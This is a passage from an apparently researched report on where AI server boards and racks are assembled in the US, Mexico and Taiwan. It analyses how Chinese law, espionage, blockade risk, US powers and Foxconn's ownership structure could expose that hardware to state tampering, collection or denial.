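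The imports also include finished motherboards and assembled circuit boards for servers, so Q-Edge may solder some boards in Houston and receive others complete. But the list also includes smartwatches, phones and laptops, and a company has good reason to ask for permission to make more than it needs. The list therefore shows which stages Q-Edge wanted to be able to do in Houston, not how many boards it solders there.

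Judging by public statements, Foxconn's work for Nvidia in Houston is less far along than its work for Apple. In April 2025 Nvidia said that Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in the Dallas area would reach mass production within 12 to 15 months, TrendForce reported. Wistron narrowly met the deadline. Lee described the Wistron plant as the first US mass-production plant among Nvidia's ODM partners, which implies that Foxconn hadn't started mass production for Nvidia in Houston by late July 2026. In mid-2026 Nvidia still called the Houston plant "planned".

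Houston will also make Vera Rubin systems as container-sized sections of a data centre. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would be the first manufacturer to build these sections to one of Nvidia's reference designs, according to 界面's *英伟达将携手鸿海在美生产模块化AI计算单元，预计明年年初交付* (2026). The first are due in early 2027. Foxconn will install and test the computing equipment before the containers leave the factory, work that technicians would normally do at the customer's site. Foxconn's staff will therefore have access to more of the finished system, and a lab will have less opportunity to supervise the installation.

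**Socorro.** Wiwynn says its plant in Socorro, Texas, a small city just southeast of El Paso, assembles servers and integrates them into racks for Amazon. The partners' announcement quotes a vice president of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, so some of the racks probably contain Amazon's own Trainium chips. Wiwynn hasn't announced board assembly in Texas, so a rack from Socorro can go through its last two stages of assembly in the United States and still depend on boards from Asia.

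Wiwynn's plant in Socorro, Texas, began production in late 2025. Area Development's *Taiwan-Based Wiwynn Plans Socorro, Texas, Production-Testing Operations* (2025) had given the first half of 2026 as the planned start. Wiwynn expects to employ more than 2,500 people there in 2027 and 4,000 at full capacity.

**Georgetown.** Pegatron took over a 168,000-square-foot building in Georgetown, north of Austin. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) records a $20 million fit-out that was due to finish on 2 March 2026. Pegatron planned to make servers there with Nvidia's GB300 or B300 chips, with mass production expected in March, according to DIGITIMES's *Pegatron eyes 1Q26 production launch for Texas plant with Nvidia GB300 servers*. MacDailyNews' *Apple assembler Pegatron targets end-of-March completion for first American factory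 in Texas* (2026) reported that by January the company was instead promising to finish the building by the end of March and begin trial production then or in April. It is unclear whether the plant has moved from trials to mass production.

**Fremont and Nashville.** Taipei Times (2016) reported that Quanta already had server assembly plants in Fremont, California, and Nashville, Tennessee. They are much older than the new plants in Texas. This seems to contradict the description of Wistron's plant as the first among Nvidia's partners, unless that description applies only to large-scale production of Nvidia's own boards. Companies were therefore assembling servers in the United States well before they began making Nvidia's newest boards there.

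Quanta now wants mostly rack integration orders, some of which include multi-rack testing. In January 2026 it aimed to double its capacity for these orders within the year, but it was cautious about expanding in Tennessee because power there was limited. In May its subsidiary Quanta Manufacturing Nashville instead leased a factory in Fremont for ten years and about $61.7 million, according to Washinmura's *Quanta's US Subsidiary Leases Factory Facility in Fremont* (2026), a repost of the company's filing. The subsidiary's name could lead a buyer to look for the plant in the wrong state. Reshore Now's *Quanta Computer commits to major expansion in Fremont* (2026) lists a further expansion for AI servers, with 2,000 jobs and a date of 2028.

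**Other American plants.** Inventec has announced an AI server plant in Texas, its first US factory. Wistron planned to convert a California plant from medical products to AI servers. Supermicro, an American company, has applied to use a foreign-trade zone for a plant in California. The Federal Register (2026) notice lists AI servers among the finished products and GPUs, memory, assembled circuit boards and steel chassis among the imports, which suggests that Supermicro's American-made servers still use boards from abroad.

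Together these plants can cover every stage from boards to tested racks, but the stages take place in different buildings, which often belong to different companies. A rack could start as boards in Fort Worth, go to Mexico for server assembly, and return to Texas for rack integration. A buyer who wants all the assembly done in the United States has to specify each stage, because "made in Texas" could describe just one of them.

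### Malaysia, Thailand and Czechia

Wiwynn's sites in Johor Bahru make Malaysia the clearest alternative to Taiwan for boards. The company's Czech plant depends on boards made elsewhere. Thailand is becoming more important to Quanta, which in January 2026 planned to put most of its investment there and in the United States. Foxconn has been expanding in India, Vietnam and North America. Plants in these countries give buyers another source if a dispute stops exports from Taiwan or Mexico, but only if those plants don't depend on Taiwanese boards.

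### Why announced investments say little about capacity

Two totals for Taiwanese investment in Texas seem to conflict. Kelly estimates that Taiwanese companies disclosed plans worth $5.3 billion in 2025 alone. Wang (2026), in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*, counts only $2.9 billion since January 2024, a period almost two years longer.

Kelly's total covers Taiwanese companies in general, while Wang's covers only the factory-related purchases and plans of eight electronics manufacturers. GlobalWafers, which makes the silicon discs on which other companies build chips, could account for most of the gap. It announced a $4 billion expansion north of Dallas in 2025. If Kelly's total includes that expansion, all the other companies together planned only $1.3 billion.

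That amount is plausible. As of October 2025, Wistron planned to spend $761 million in Fort Worth, according to Lee and Chen's *Wistron, Nvidia bring digital twin manufacturing to the US AI supply chain*. Wiwynn had announced $150 million, and Foxconn's affiliate had spent $142 million on the Houston buildings. Together these come to about $1.05 billion, which leaves $250 million for Pegatron, Inventec and the rest. So perhaps three quarters of the $5.3 billion was not for assembling servers. The $2.9 billion also includes plans as well as completed purchases, so companies may not have spent all of it.

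Figures for a single plant can also vary widely. The table gives three that Wiwynn or its local partners have published for Socorro.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $150 million | The original manufacturing and testing plant |
| August 2026 | More than $275 million | An expansion of the campus |
| September 2026 | More than $1.6 billion | Wiwynn's investment in the Texas facility |

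The last figure probably includes equipment and later phases, but Wiwynn hasn't published a breakdown. The terms of the local tax incentive are a better guide to what the company has agreed to do. According to the City of Socorro's *Wiwynn Technology Corporation Expands in Socorro, TX* (2026), to receive a tax rebate of up to $1.8 million, Wiwynn must invest at least $146.5 million in equipment and building improvements and create 2,000 jobs within four years. That minimum investment is about half of the expansion's headline figure and less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion.

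Other sums don't measure investment in factories. Nvidia's commitment to make up to $500 billion of AI systems in the United States refers to the value of the products, most of which comes from the chips. Quanta's board approved $550 million of new capital for its American subsidiary in May 2026, but PR Times' *Quanta announces indirect cash capital increase of US$550 million for US subsidiary* (2026) links the money to growing business and a change in how the subsidiary operates. Some of it could pay for components, which are very expensive for a company that builds AI racks.

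A plant can also handle very valuable hardware after a small investment. Pegatron's fit-out in Georgetown cost about as much as five GB300 racks at the price Huang gave. The size of an investment is therefore weak evidence of a plant's production stages, monthly output or start date, and a buyer comparing plants should ask for these directly.

### Dependence on Taiwan until at least 2028

American buyers will probably depend on Taiwan for GPU boards until at least 2028, because most of the planned expansion in North America is in server assembly and rack integration. Wiwynn aims to double its capacity by 2027, which would increase its need for boards from Tainan and Johor Bahru unless it also starts making them in North America. Quanta's new capacity in Fremont, due in 2028, would also need boards.

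Wistron has the clearest plan to make more boards in the United States. It wants to build a second plant in Fort Worth, D2, twice the size of the first. If output grew in proportion to size, the two plants would make 60,000 to 150,000 boards a month, or 30 to 75 percent of average monthly demand in 2026. Demand is still growing. CSIS expects the United States to invest more than $2.7 trillion in data centres by 2030, about 54 percent of it in semiconductors.

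Wistron's first plant started mass production in July 2026, 15 months after the company bought the site. Wistron had originally expected to start in the first quarter. If it began the second plant in January 2027 and took as long, mass production would start in April 2028, and the plant would then need time to reach full output. Wistron could move faster because it already has a design and workforce, or more slowly if it has trouble getting power.

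Foxconn could shorten this timetable if Houston and Guadalajara start making Nvidia boards in large numbers. It has the money to try, since it planned to raise capital spending by more than 30 percent in 2026. But *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that customers have already booked its capacity through 2028. A lab that wants boards from a particular American plant may therefore have to wait or depend on a hyperscaler that reserved the capacity earlier.

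A few important buyers could stop depending on Taiwanese board plants sooner than the rest of the market. The Fort Worth plant is planned to make tens of thousands of boards a month, enough to fill at least 550 racks, and a single lab could in principle reserve all of them. Those racks would still contain memory, circuit boards and other parts from Asia, and they would come from a Taiwanese company's factory. A buyer trying to reduce its exposure to an export stoppage would gain the most, because a dispute that closed Taiwan's ports wouldn't immediately stop a Texas plant with enough parts in stock.

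## What governments can do at a factory in each country

A government can act openly at a factory on its own territory, through its laws, courts and inspectors. A foreign government usually has to work in secret, by recruiting an employee or breaking into a computer network. A manufacturer has good reason to tell its customers about a spy, but local law may forbid it from telling them about a government demand.

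The table gives the most plausible route to each kind of interference. These are rough judgements, and the public evidence is much better for China than for Mexico.

| Factory in | Tampering | Collection | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Officials demand access to the plant and secrecy about it | Officials examine files and question staff | Export bans and emergency orders |
| Taiwan | An insider, most likely working for China | Insiders, or staff under pressure when they travel to China | A Chinese blockade |
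| Mexico | An insider working for a foreign service, perhaps through criminals | The same | Theft, or trouble at the US border |
| United States | An insider, with a higher risk of arrest | Insiders or network intrusion | US export controls, which mainly threaten foreign buyers |

### China's duty to assist intelligence work

Chinese law matters even for racks assembled elsewhere, because factories in China still make many of their parts. Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" and must keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers question people, examine their files and take over vehicles, buildings and communications equipment. Under Article 18, the agencies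 can ask customs officials to exempt goods from inspection.

At a factory, these powers are best suited to gathering information. Officers could ask for the order book, board designs or test results, and the managers who handed them over couldn't warn the customer. The law doesn't mention altering products, but it sets no clear limit on what "assist" means, so an agency could plausibly use the law to get its own engineers onto a production line.

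Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the law requires. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads it broadly. The law never defines "intelligence", and its concept of national security covers the economy and technology as well as military matters. It gives no one an explicit right to refuse a request. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but doesn't specify whether failing to help counts as obstruction, and it gives companies no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

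Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued for a narrower reading of Article 7 in 2024. He doubts that it requires people to actively help gather information, since the law has no penalty for simply not helping. The phrase "according to law" also means that other statutes apply, such as the one protecting personal information. Article 11 describes intelligence mainly as information about foreign-linked activity that endangers China, which suggests a defensive purpose.

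The two readings differ less in practice than as interpretations of the law. Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, writes that the law confirmed an existing practice, which rests on the state's power over people rather than on any statute. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying what already happened. Repealing Article 7 would therefore probably change little for the manager of a plant in Shenzhen.

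### Taiwanese plants in China and Chinese staff abroad

The scope of the law matters more outside China, where Chinese officials can't simply walk into a plant. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to "organizations" and citizens. Tanner saw the change as a concession to companies, though perhaps not a useful one. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, argues the opposite, that the drafters chose a catch-all term.

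Mannheimer Swartling reads the duty as covering every company established in China, whoever owns it. A Taiwanese manufacturer's Chinese plant would have to help, but its parent company in Taipei would not. The table applies this reading to the people and companies that might work on a rack.

| Person or company | Duty to assist | What Beijing could use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese manufacturer's plant in China | Yes | Police, permits and local managers |
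| The parent company in Taiwan | No, if Taiwan counts as foreign | Its plants, staff and sales in China |
| The same company's plant in Mexico or Texas | No | Pressure through the parent |
| Chinese citizen working at that plant | Arguably yes | Family and property in China |
| Chinese manufacturer's plant abroad | Arguably yes | The parent's power to choose managers |

The firm warns that it interpreted an English translation literally and did not examine how Chinese courts would apply the law. In 2018, the telecoms company Huawei, which had an obvious interest in the question, submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. That opinion concluded instead that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

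Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China complicates the table. A Chinese official who applied the claim strictly could treat Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens and Foxconn as a Chinese organisation. Beijing can't enforce this in Taiwan, but it could matter to a Taiwanese engineer visiting a plant in China.

NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, warns that the law may force Chinese nationals who work locally for American companies to assist. Carlsson argues that relatives or property in China give the state more practical leverage than citizenship does, and that China's leaders also consider people of Chinese descent within their reach. A buyer that barred Chinese citizens from working on its racks would therefore miss many people Beijing could pressure, while also rejecting many whom no intelligence service has ever approached.

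### Reporting software flaws to the state

A separate rule could give Chinese intelligence a way into racks that no one in China has touched. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report security flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and a national emergency response centre, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Companies must also keep logs of the flaw reports they receive for at least six months, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

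If engineers at a Taiwanese manufacturer's Chinese plant found a flaw in a management controller's firmware, they would probably have to report it to the Chinese government within two days, although a fix could take weeks. If the company also used that firmware in Texas, the racks there would have the same flaw, and an intelligence service could attack them over a network without altering any hardware. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that the reporting duty also covers hardware flaws and that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws reported to the government.

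Some evidence suggests that the 2021 rule led to more attacks. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the following year and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. State Security also receives flaws through a separate database. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

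China enforces the reporting duty. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it hadn't reported a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba didn't make. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect customers, but in July 2025 it limited this access in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A server manufacturer could similarly keep firmware development and unpatched flaws away from its Chinese staff.

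### Rules against leaving Chinese suppliers

In 2026 China also gave itself more power to punish companies that stop buying from it. The main measure, State Council Order 834, took effect on 7 April. Article 15 lets officials investigate foreign companies that "interrupt normal transactions" with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, if this harms or threatens the security of China's supply chains. The state can then bar the company from trading with China, investing there or dealing with Chinese companies. The penalties can extend to any organisation the company controls. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* includes a full translation of the order.

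Zhong Lun writes that moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia could fall under Article 15. *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, likewise says that the order covers commercial decisions as well as foreign governments' actions. Replacing one cable supplier would probably do too little harm to qualify. Microsoft's reported demand for servers made mostly from non-Chinese parts looks riskier, because it excludes suppliers for being in China.

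China's commerce ministry issued 22 articles of rules for industrial and supply chain security investigations in June, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026). White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* advises companies to prepare for dawn raids and for questions about sourcing, stock levels and suppliers they have dropped.

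The order could also make parts harder to trace. Article 13 allows action against anyone who gathers supply chain information in breach of Chinese law. The translated text does not ban all audits, but Carlsson notes that China's secrecy and counter-espionage laws define protected information vaguely. A cautious supplier may therefore refuse to tell a buyer which factory made a circuit board, even if answering would be legal.

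On 30 November 2026, three US government bodies warned companies about Order 834 and five related decrees. They said China could punish companies for due diligence, audits and attempts to reduce dependence on a single Chinese supplier, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). Decree 837 limits transfers of technology, data and technical staff abroad, which could slow a manufacturer that wants to move a production line. Decree 835 lets China blacklist companies that follow foreign rules it considers unjustified.

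EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day. The US government wants companies to rely less on China, so its interpretation isn't neutral. The two known uses of Decree 835 concerned European Union investigations of a security equipment company and an online retailer, neither of which assembles AI servers.

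Taiwanese manufacturers are particularly exposed to conflicts between Chinese and US law because many have plants in China and customers in America. According to the Taipei Times, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with Beijing, said that obeying US restrictions could breach Chinese law, while ignoring them could bring US sanctions. The council expects companies to need separate supply chains and computer systems for China. Separating them would be expensive, but it could help an American lab if staff in China could no longer see records of the lab's racks.

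China has already used denial against Taiwanese organisations, restricting exports to several in the defence and aerospace industries in July 2025. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's defence ministry responded that it wanted suppliers to manufacture in Taiwan and end their reliance on China. *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that Beijing could also withhold older types of chip during a crisis over Taiwan. The memo presents this as a scenario and gives no evidence of a plan. Power supplies and fans use such chips, but these parts are cheap enough for a manufacturer to stockpile, whereas several months' supply of GPU boards would cost billions of dollars.

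### Espionage and recruitment in Taiwan

Taiwan's government has little reason to sabotage American labs, since it depends on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support. Its clearest lawful power is export control. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to a list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a licence to ship sensitive technology to.

The greater danger is Chinese espionage. Taiwanese prosecutors charged 64 people with spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022, according to Taiwan's National Security Bureau. About two thirds were serving or retired members of the armed forces, so these figures are weak evidence of spying in factories.

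In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for illegally poaching engineers. It alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to hide its presence. Even an engineer who changes jobs only for a higher salary may take along knowledge of board designs and test procedures, which an attacker would need to alter a board without causing obvious faults.

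Since Taiwan strengthened its National Security Act in 2022, stealing its most important technologies on behalf of China or another hostile power has carried a sentence of up to 12 years in prison. In August 2025 prosecutors used the act to charge three people with taking files about the most advanced manufacturing process at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, rather than China. TSMC said its own monitoring had detected the activity. A server manufacturer with thinner profit margins may not watch its staff as closely.

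All these technology cases involved collecting information rather than altering a product, but they show that outsiders can find willing insiders at companies with strong security.

China can also pressure people who travel or have relatives there. In early 2026 Beijing said it was investigating the Taiwanese interior minister's nephew, who held senior positions at three companies in China, Taipei Times reported. The case was political, but officials could treat an engineer's family the same way. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council listed danger to business staff in China among the risks of Order 834, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan warns of 'compliance trap' as China enacts supply chain security regulation* (2026).

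In August 2026 the council warned again, this time about vague national security provisions in China's new entry and exit rules. Its head, Chiu Chui-cheng, said the rules mostly put existing controls into law, according to Focus Taiwan's *China's new entry-exit rules could raise risks for Taiwanese*. Staff who work on boards for American labs and also visit Chinese plants are therefore more exposed than colleagues who stay in Taiwan. Beijing can also put pressure on a company through its shares and assets.

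### What a blockade would do to board supply

China could use ships and aircraft to stop Taiwan's trade, cutting off supply without access to the island's factories. In April, China had almost 100 navy and coast guard ships at sea in the region, compared with the normal 50 to 60, according to a Reuters report relayed by Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Such deployments show that China can assemble a large force, but they are weak evidence about whether it intends to use it.

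A complete blockade of Taiwan would remove enough boards for about 4,600 to 5,000 Nvidia racks a month, if Taiwan makes 85 percent of the boards for 65,000 to 70,000 racks a year. Wistron's plant in Fort Worth could supply boards for about 1,400 racks a month if it made 50,000 boards a month, the top of its likely range. Mexican plants that receive complete trays from Taiwan would have to stop once their stock ran out.

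The Fort Worth plant would eventually run short too, because its boards need chips. TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, mostly in Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Its Arizona plant makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but in late 2025 these still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. An American board plant would therefore delay the shortage only until its stock of packaged chips ran out.

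A partial blockade might do less damage. If China stopped only ships, Taiwan could still export some boards, which are light enough to fly. But Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and its stocks of natural gas last less than two weeks, so board plants could lose electricity while the airports were still open. China might also inspect cargo selectively, holding up AI hardware while letting most trade through. Insurers and airlines could stop serving Taiwan before China had intercepted any shipments.

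A blockade would also hurt China, which buys Taiwanese chips and exports goods made with them. This gives Beijing a reason not to impose one, but a buyer can't rely on it, because a government that had decided to fight over Taiwan would already have accepted heavy economic losses.

### Crime and outside services in Mexico

Mexico's government shows little sign of having the ability or motive to tamper with AI servers. It could delay exports through customs, tax or labour disputes, but that would harm one of the country's most successful industries. The United States has more reason to disrupt this trade, because nearly all the racks cross its border and it is already pressing Mexico over Chinese parts.

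Mexican institutions may give companies less help when something goes wrong. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* lists crime, corruption and a weak judiciary among investors' long-standing concerns. The post also criticises President Sheinbaum for replacing appointed judges with elected ones and weakening independent regulators. It reports that Taiwanese companies don't seem very worried and have kept investing. But their investment doesn't show that the courts would protect them, because a company can make good profits in a country where it would struggle to win a case against a corrupt official or a thief.

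Foreign intelligence services operate in Mexico. In March 2022 General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that Russia's military intelligence service had more personnel there than in any other country outside Russia. Mexico's then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said he had no information about this. VanHerck was talking about access to the United States in general and didn't mention factories. Still, a service with people already in Mexico could try to recruit someone at a plant in Ciudad Juárez without entering the United States.

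Organised crime gives foreign intelligence services a second possible route. Plants already guard against gangs, mainly because gangs steal chips. The same gangs might also sell a foreign service access to a guard they have bribed, tell it a truck's route, or threaten a worker's family on its behalf. There is no public evidence that this has happened with AI servers, and it is probably rarer than ordinary theft because reselling stolen GPUs is an easier way for criminals to make money.

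Manufacturers publish almost nothing about how they vet staff in Mexico, so it is hard to compare their plants with those in Taiwan or Texas. Fast growth like Wiwynn's is a warning sign, as is the labour shortage that helped push Pegatron to automate its Mexican line. A plant that struggles to fill jobs has less freedom to reject applicants and less time to check their references. Temporary workers, cleaners and truck drivers may work for other companies with different vetting standards. Weak vetting is more serious at the Mexican plants that do rack integration, because an insider can most easily single out a customer at that stage.

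### American safeguards and American powers

A company in the United States has more ways to resist its own government than a company in China does. Tanner contrasts China's intelligence law with an American executive order that defines and limits intelligence activities, and notes that companies have gone to court over demands for information. In 2016, for example, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a suspect's iPhone. Apple refused and fought the order in public, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

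American police and counterintelligence officers can also help a manufacturer that suspects a spy. But a commercial server plant doesn't have to screen its workers as strictly as a plant that makes classified equipment. Wiwynn's plan to hire thousands of people in Socorro, Texas, gives foreign intelligence services some of the same opportunities as fast growth in Mexico. An agent in Texas faces a greater risk of prison than one in Mexico, which should deter some attempts but perhaps not a top-priority operation.

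Buyers in other countries must also consider American power. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and could do the same to other countries. An association backed by China's internet regulator has also accused American hackers of exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's email software to control a defence company's servers for nearly a year, according to Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025). The association did not name the companies involved. Its accusation mirrors American fears about China's flaw-reporting rule.

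The closest parallel to American worries about hardware is a dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors (hidden ways to gain access). It cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied building in any back door.

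The claims are weak evidence that the H20 had one. Describing something a chip could do doesn't prove that Nvidia made it do so, and Beijing had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the regulator's concern was reasonable in principle. An American lab that distrusts a Chinese circuit board does so for a similar reason, that a government might use its power over the manufacturer.

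The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, made the concern more plausible. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The government would then study further features, such as the ability to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years. According to CSIS, the draft does not require kill switches, and it bars features that would weaken security or disable a chip without due process.

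Supporters say that a firmware update and a network of trusted servers would be enough to check a chip's location without collecting users' data. Critics reply that smugglers could fake the location, and that regular contact with an outside server would give hackers another way in. CSIS is more worried about losing foreign buyers' trust. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. That chip helped foreign competitors win customers who didn't want American surveillance. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they fear American control through its software.

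A buyer in Europe or the Gulf gains little protection from American export controls by choosing a rack from Taiwan instead of Texas, because the controls apply to Nvidia's chips wherever another company assembles them. The choice could offer more protection against tampering in transit, since the rack wouldn't have to enter the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers. But the buyer would depend more on Taiwan's ports and airports staying open.

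## How ownership gives a state leverage over a manufacturer

A government with no legal power over a plant may still have power over the company that owns it. American security officials call this foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Among the makers of AI racks, it matters most for Foxconn, because a company registered in Shenzhen and listed in Shanghai owns much of Foxconn's server business, including plants in Mexico and Texas.

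### What counts as foreign ownership, control or influence

eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* sets out the American test for companies that want access to classified information. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest could direct its management or operations in a way that might expose secrets or harm a classified contract. That power can come from shares, contracts or influence over who joins the board, and it counts even if the foreign interest has not used it.

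Officials also consider who owns the parent companies, whether a foreign government has a stake, and the company's record on espionage and technology transfer. To satisfy the officials, a company may have to change a loan agreement, clear a problem debt or reduce its income from abroad. A foreign parent that owns the company outright can transfer its voting rights to American citizens with no previous ties to either business.

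Commercial server plants don't have to pass this test. But the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for supplier reviews, and the guidance it reproduces includes FOCI in those reviews. A Taiwanese company's plant in Texas would be under FOCI simply because its parent is foreign, so a buyer also needs to know which government could put pressure on the company, and how. The table gives rough judgements for Beijing.

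| Channel | What Beijing could do | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and directors | Influence who manages the company and its foreign plants | Tampering, collection |
| Stock market listing | Demand documents, investigate or suspend trading | Collection |
| Loans | Tell state banks not to renew them | Denial |
| Factories and land | Inspect, fine or close them | Denial, or as a threat to get something else |
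| Staff and relatives | Question, detain or reward them | Collection, tampering |

### Foxconn's Shanghai-listed subsidiary

In 2017, Foxconn's Taiwanese parent, Hon Hai, moved its cloud server, network equipment and some other businesses into Foxconn Industrial Internet (FII), which listed in Shanghai the following year. FII's revenue in 2025 was about 903 billion yuan, two thirds of it from cloud computing, according to Taipei Times. FII's revenue was roughly half of Hon Hai's total sales, which Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai (Foxconn) annual sales top NT$8 trillion for 1st time* (2026) puts at $257 billion.

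Hon Hai controls 84.16 percent of FII's shares and votes through other companies, according to *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report FII published under its Chinese name, 工业富联. A Hong Kong company holds about 37 percent of FII, three mainland Chinese companies together hold 33 percent, and companies registered elsewhere hold most of the rest of Hon Hai's stake.

Hon Hai can therefore normally choose FII's board, which grew from seven to nine members in July 2026. When FII listed, Hon Hai promised not to overstep its authority by interfering in FII's management, but it kept its voting rights.

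Hon Hai's votes in FII would be less secure in a serious dispute with Beijing. If Chinese authorities stopped the three mainland companies from voting, Hon Hai would still control about 51 percent of FII's shares. If they also stopped the Hong Kong company, Hon Hai would control only about 14 percent, slightly less than the 16 percent that other investors hold. Such a seizure would be extreme and hard to hide, so a foreign customer would probably hear about it.

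Beijing could also act less openly. FII is a Chinese company, so on the broad reading of China's intelligence law it must help the security services even though its owner is Taiwanese. Officials could ask managers in Shenzhen for something, and the managers could pass the request on to a foreign plant as an ordinary business instruction. Staff at the plant might not know that it came from officials.

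### Which companies build the servers

FII's main company in Houston is Ingrasys Technology USA. According to Hon Hai's *Subsidiary, CLOUD NETWORK TECHNOLOGY SINGAPORE PTE. LTD. obtaining FII HOLDINGS USA INC* (2025), FII's Singapore subsidiary Cloud Network Technology and a Hungarian affiliate own FII Holdings USA, which owns all of Ingrasys Technology USA.

The same Singapore subsidiary owns nearly all of FII AMC Mexico, according to *Hon Hai subsidiary invests $84 million in Mexican unit* (2025). Hon Hai (2026) disclosed that the subsidiary put another $124 million into FII AMC Mexico in March 2026, and $12.7 million into Ingrasys Technology Mexico. Ingrasys Technology Mexico dates from 2021 and assembles servers, according to TechNode's *Foxconn expands its server assembly business in Mexico with $10 million investment* (2024).

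FII also has a plant in Jalisco that has started making AI servers, according to Mexico News Daily's *Foxconn invests US $168M to expand AI server production at Jalisco plant*. That doesn't establish whether Foxconn's planned GB200 plant in Guadalajara, the state capital, has opened. Yicai's *Foxconn Unit to Buy USD46.2 Million Mexico Plant for AI Server Boost* describes an FII unit's plan to buy factory buildings in Tlaquepaque, a city next to Guadalajara, from Hon Hai. A sale between Foxconn companies can change which parent company owns a plant while the plant keeps the Foxconn name.

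| Place | Company | Owner | Known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taoyuan and Hukou, Taiwan | Ingrasys Technology | Hon Hai; unclear whether through FII | AI server production |
| Mexico | FII AMC Mexico | FII, through Singapore | Probably AI servers |
| Mexico | Ingrasys Technology Mexico | FII, at least in part | Server assembly |
| Houston | Ingrasys Technology USA | FII, through Singapore and Hungary | Takes orders, owns factory property |
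| Houston | Foxconn Assembly LLC | Hon Hai; unclear whether through FII | Leases two plants, probably for AI servers |
| Houston | Q-Edge | Hon Hai; unclear whether through FII | AI servers for Apple |

The Taiwanese lines in the table come from the Taipei Times, which reported that Ingrasys was expanding at sites in Luzhu, Hukou and a free trade zone. Hon Hai probably owns the Taiwanese company directly, because Taiwan restricts investment by mainland companies and by foreign companies that they control.

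"Foxconn Houston" could mean any of three companies, so a buyer should ask for the exact company name. Ingrasys bought, and may still own, the buildings that Q-Edge now leases. Sources told Taipei Times at the time of the purchase that the site would serve customers other than Apple. Foxconn Assembly LLC separately leased two Houston plants with 601,600 square feet of space, according to TrendForce's *Foxconn Leased Texas Plants to Expand AI Server Capacity* (2025).

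Sales figures don't show which factory built the servers either. Ingrasys Technology USA had revenue of 179 billion yuan (about $26 billion) in the first half of 2026 but a profit of only 48 million yuan. FII describes it as a company that takes orders, so much of that revenue could come from racks built in Mexico or Taiwan.

### How much FII still has in China

About 75 percent of FII's assets were outside mainland China in June 2026. The other 25 percent came to roughly 127 billion yuan, or $19 billion. These figures include cash, stock and unpaid bills as well as factories, so they don't show how much property Beijing could seize or close.

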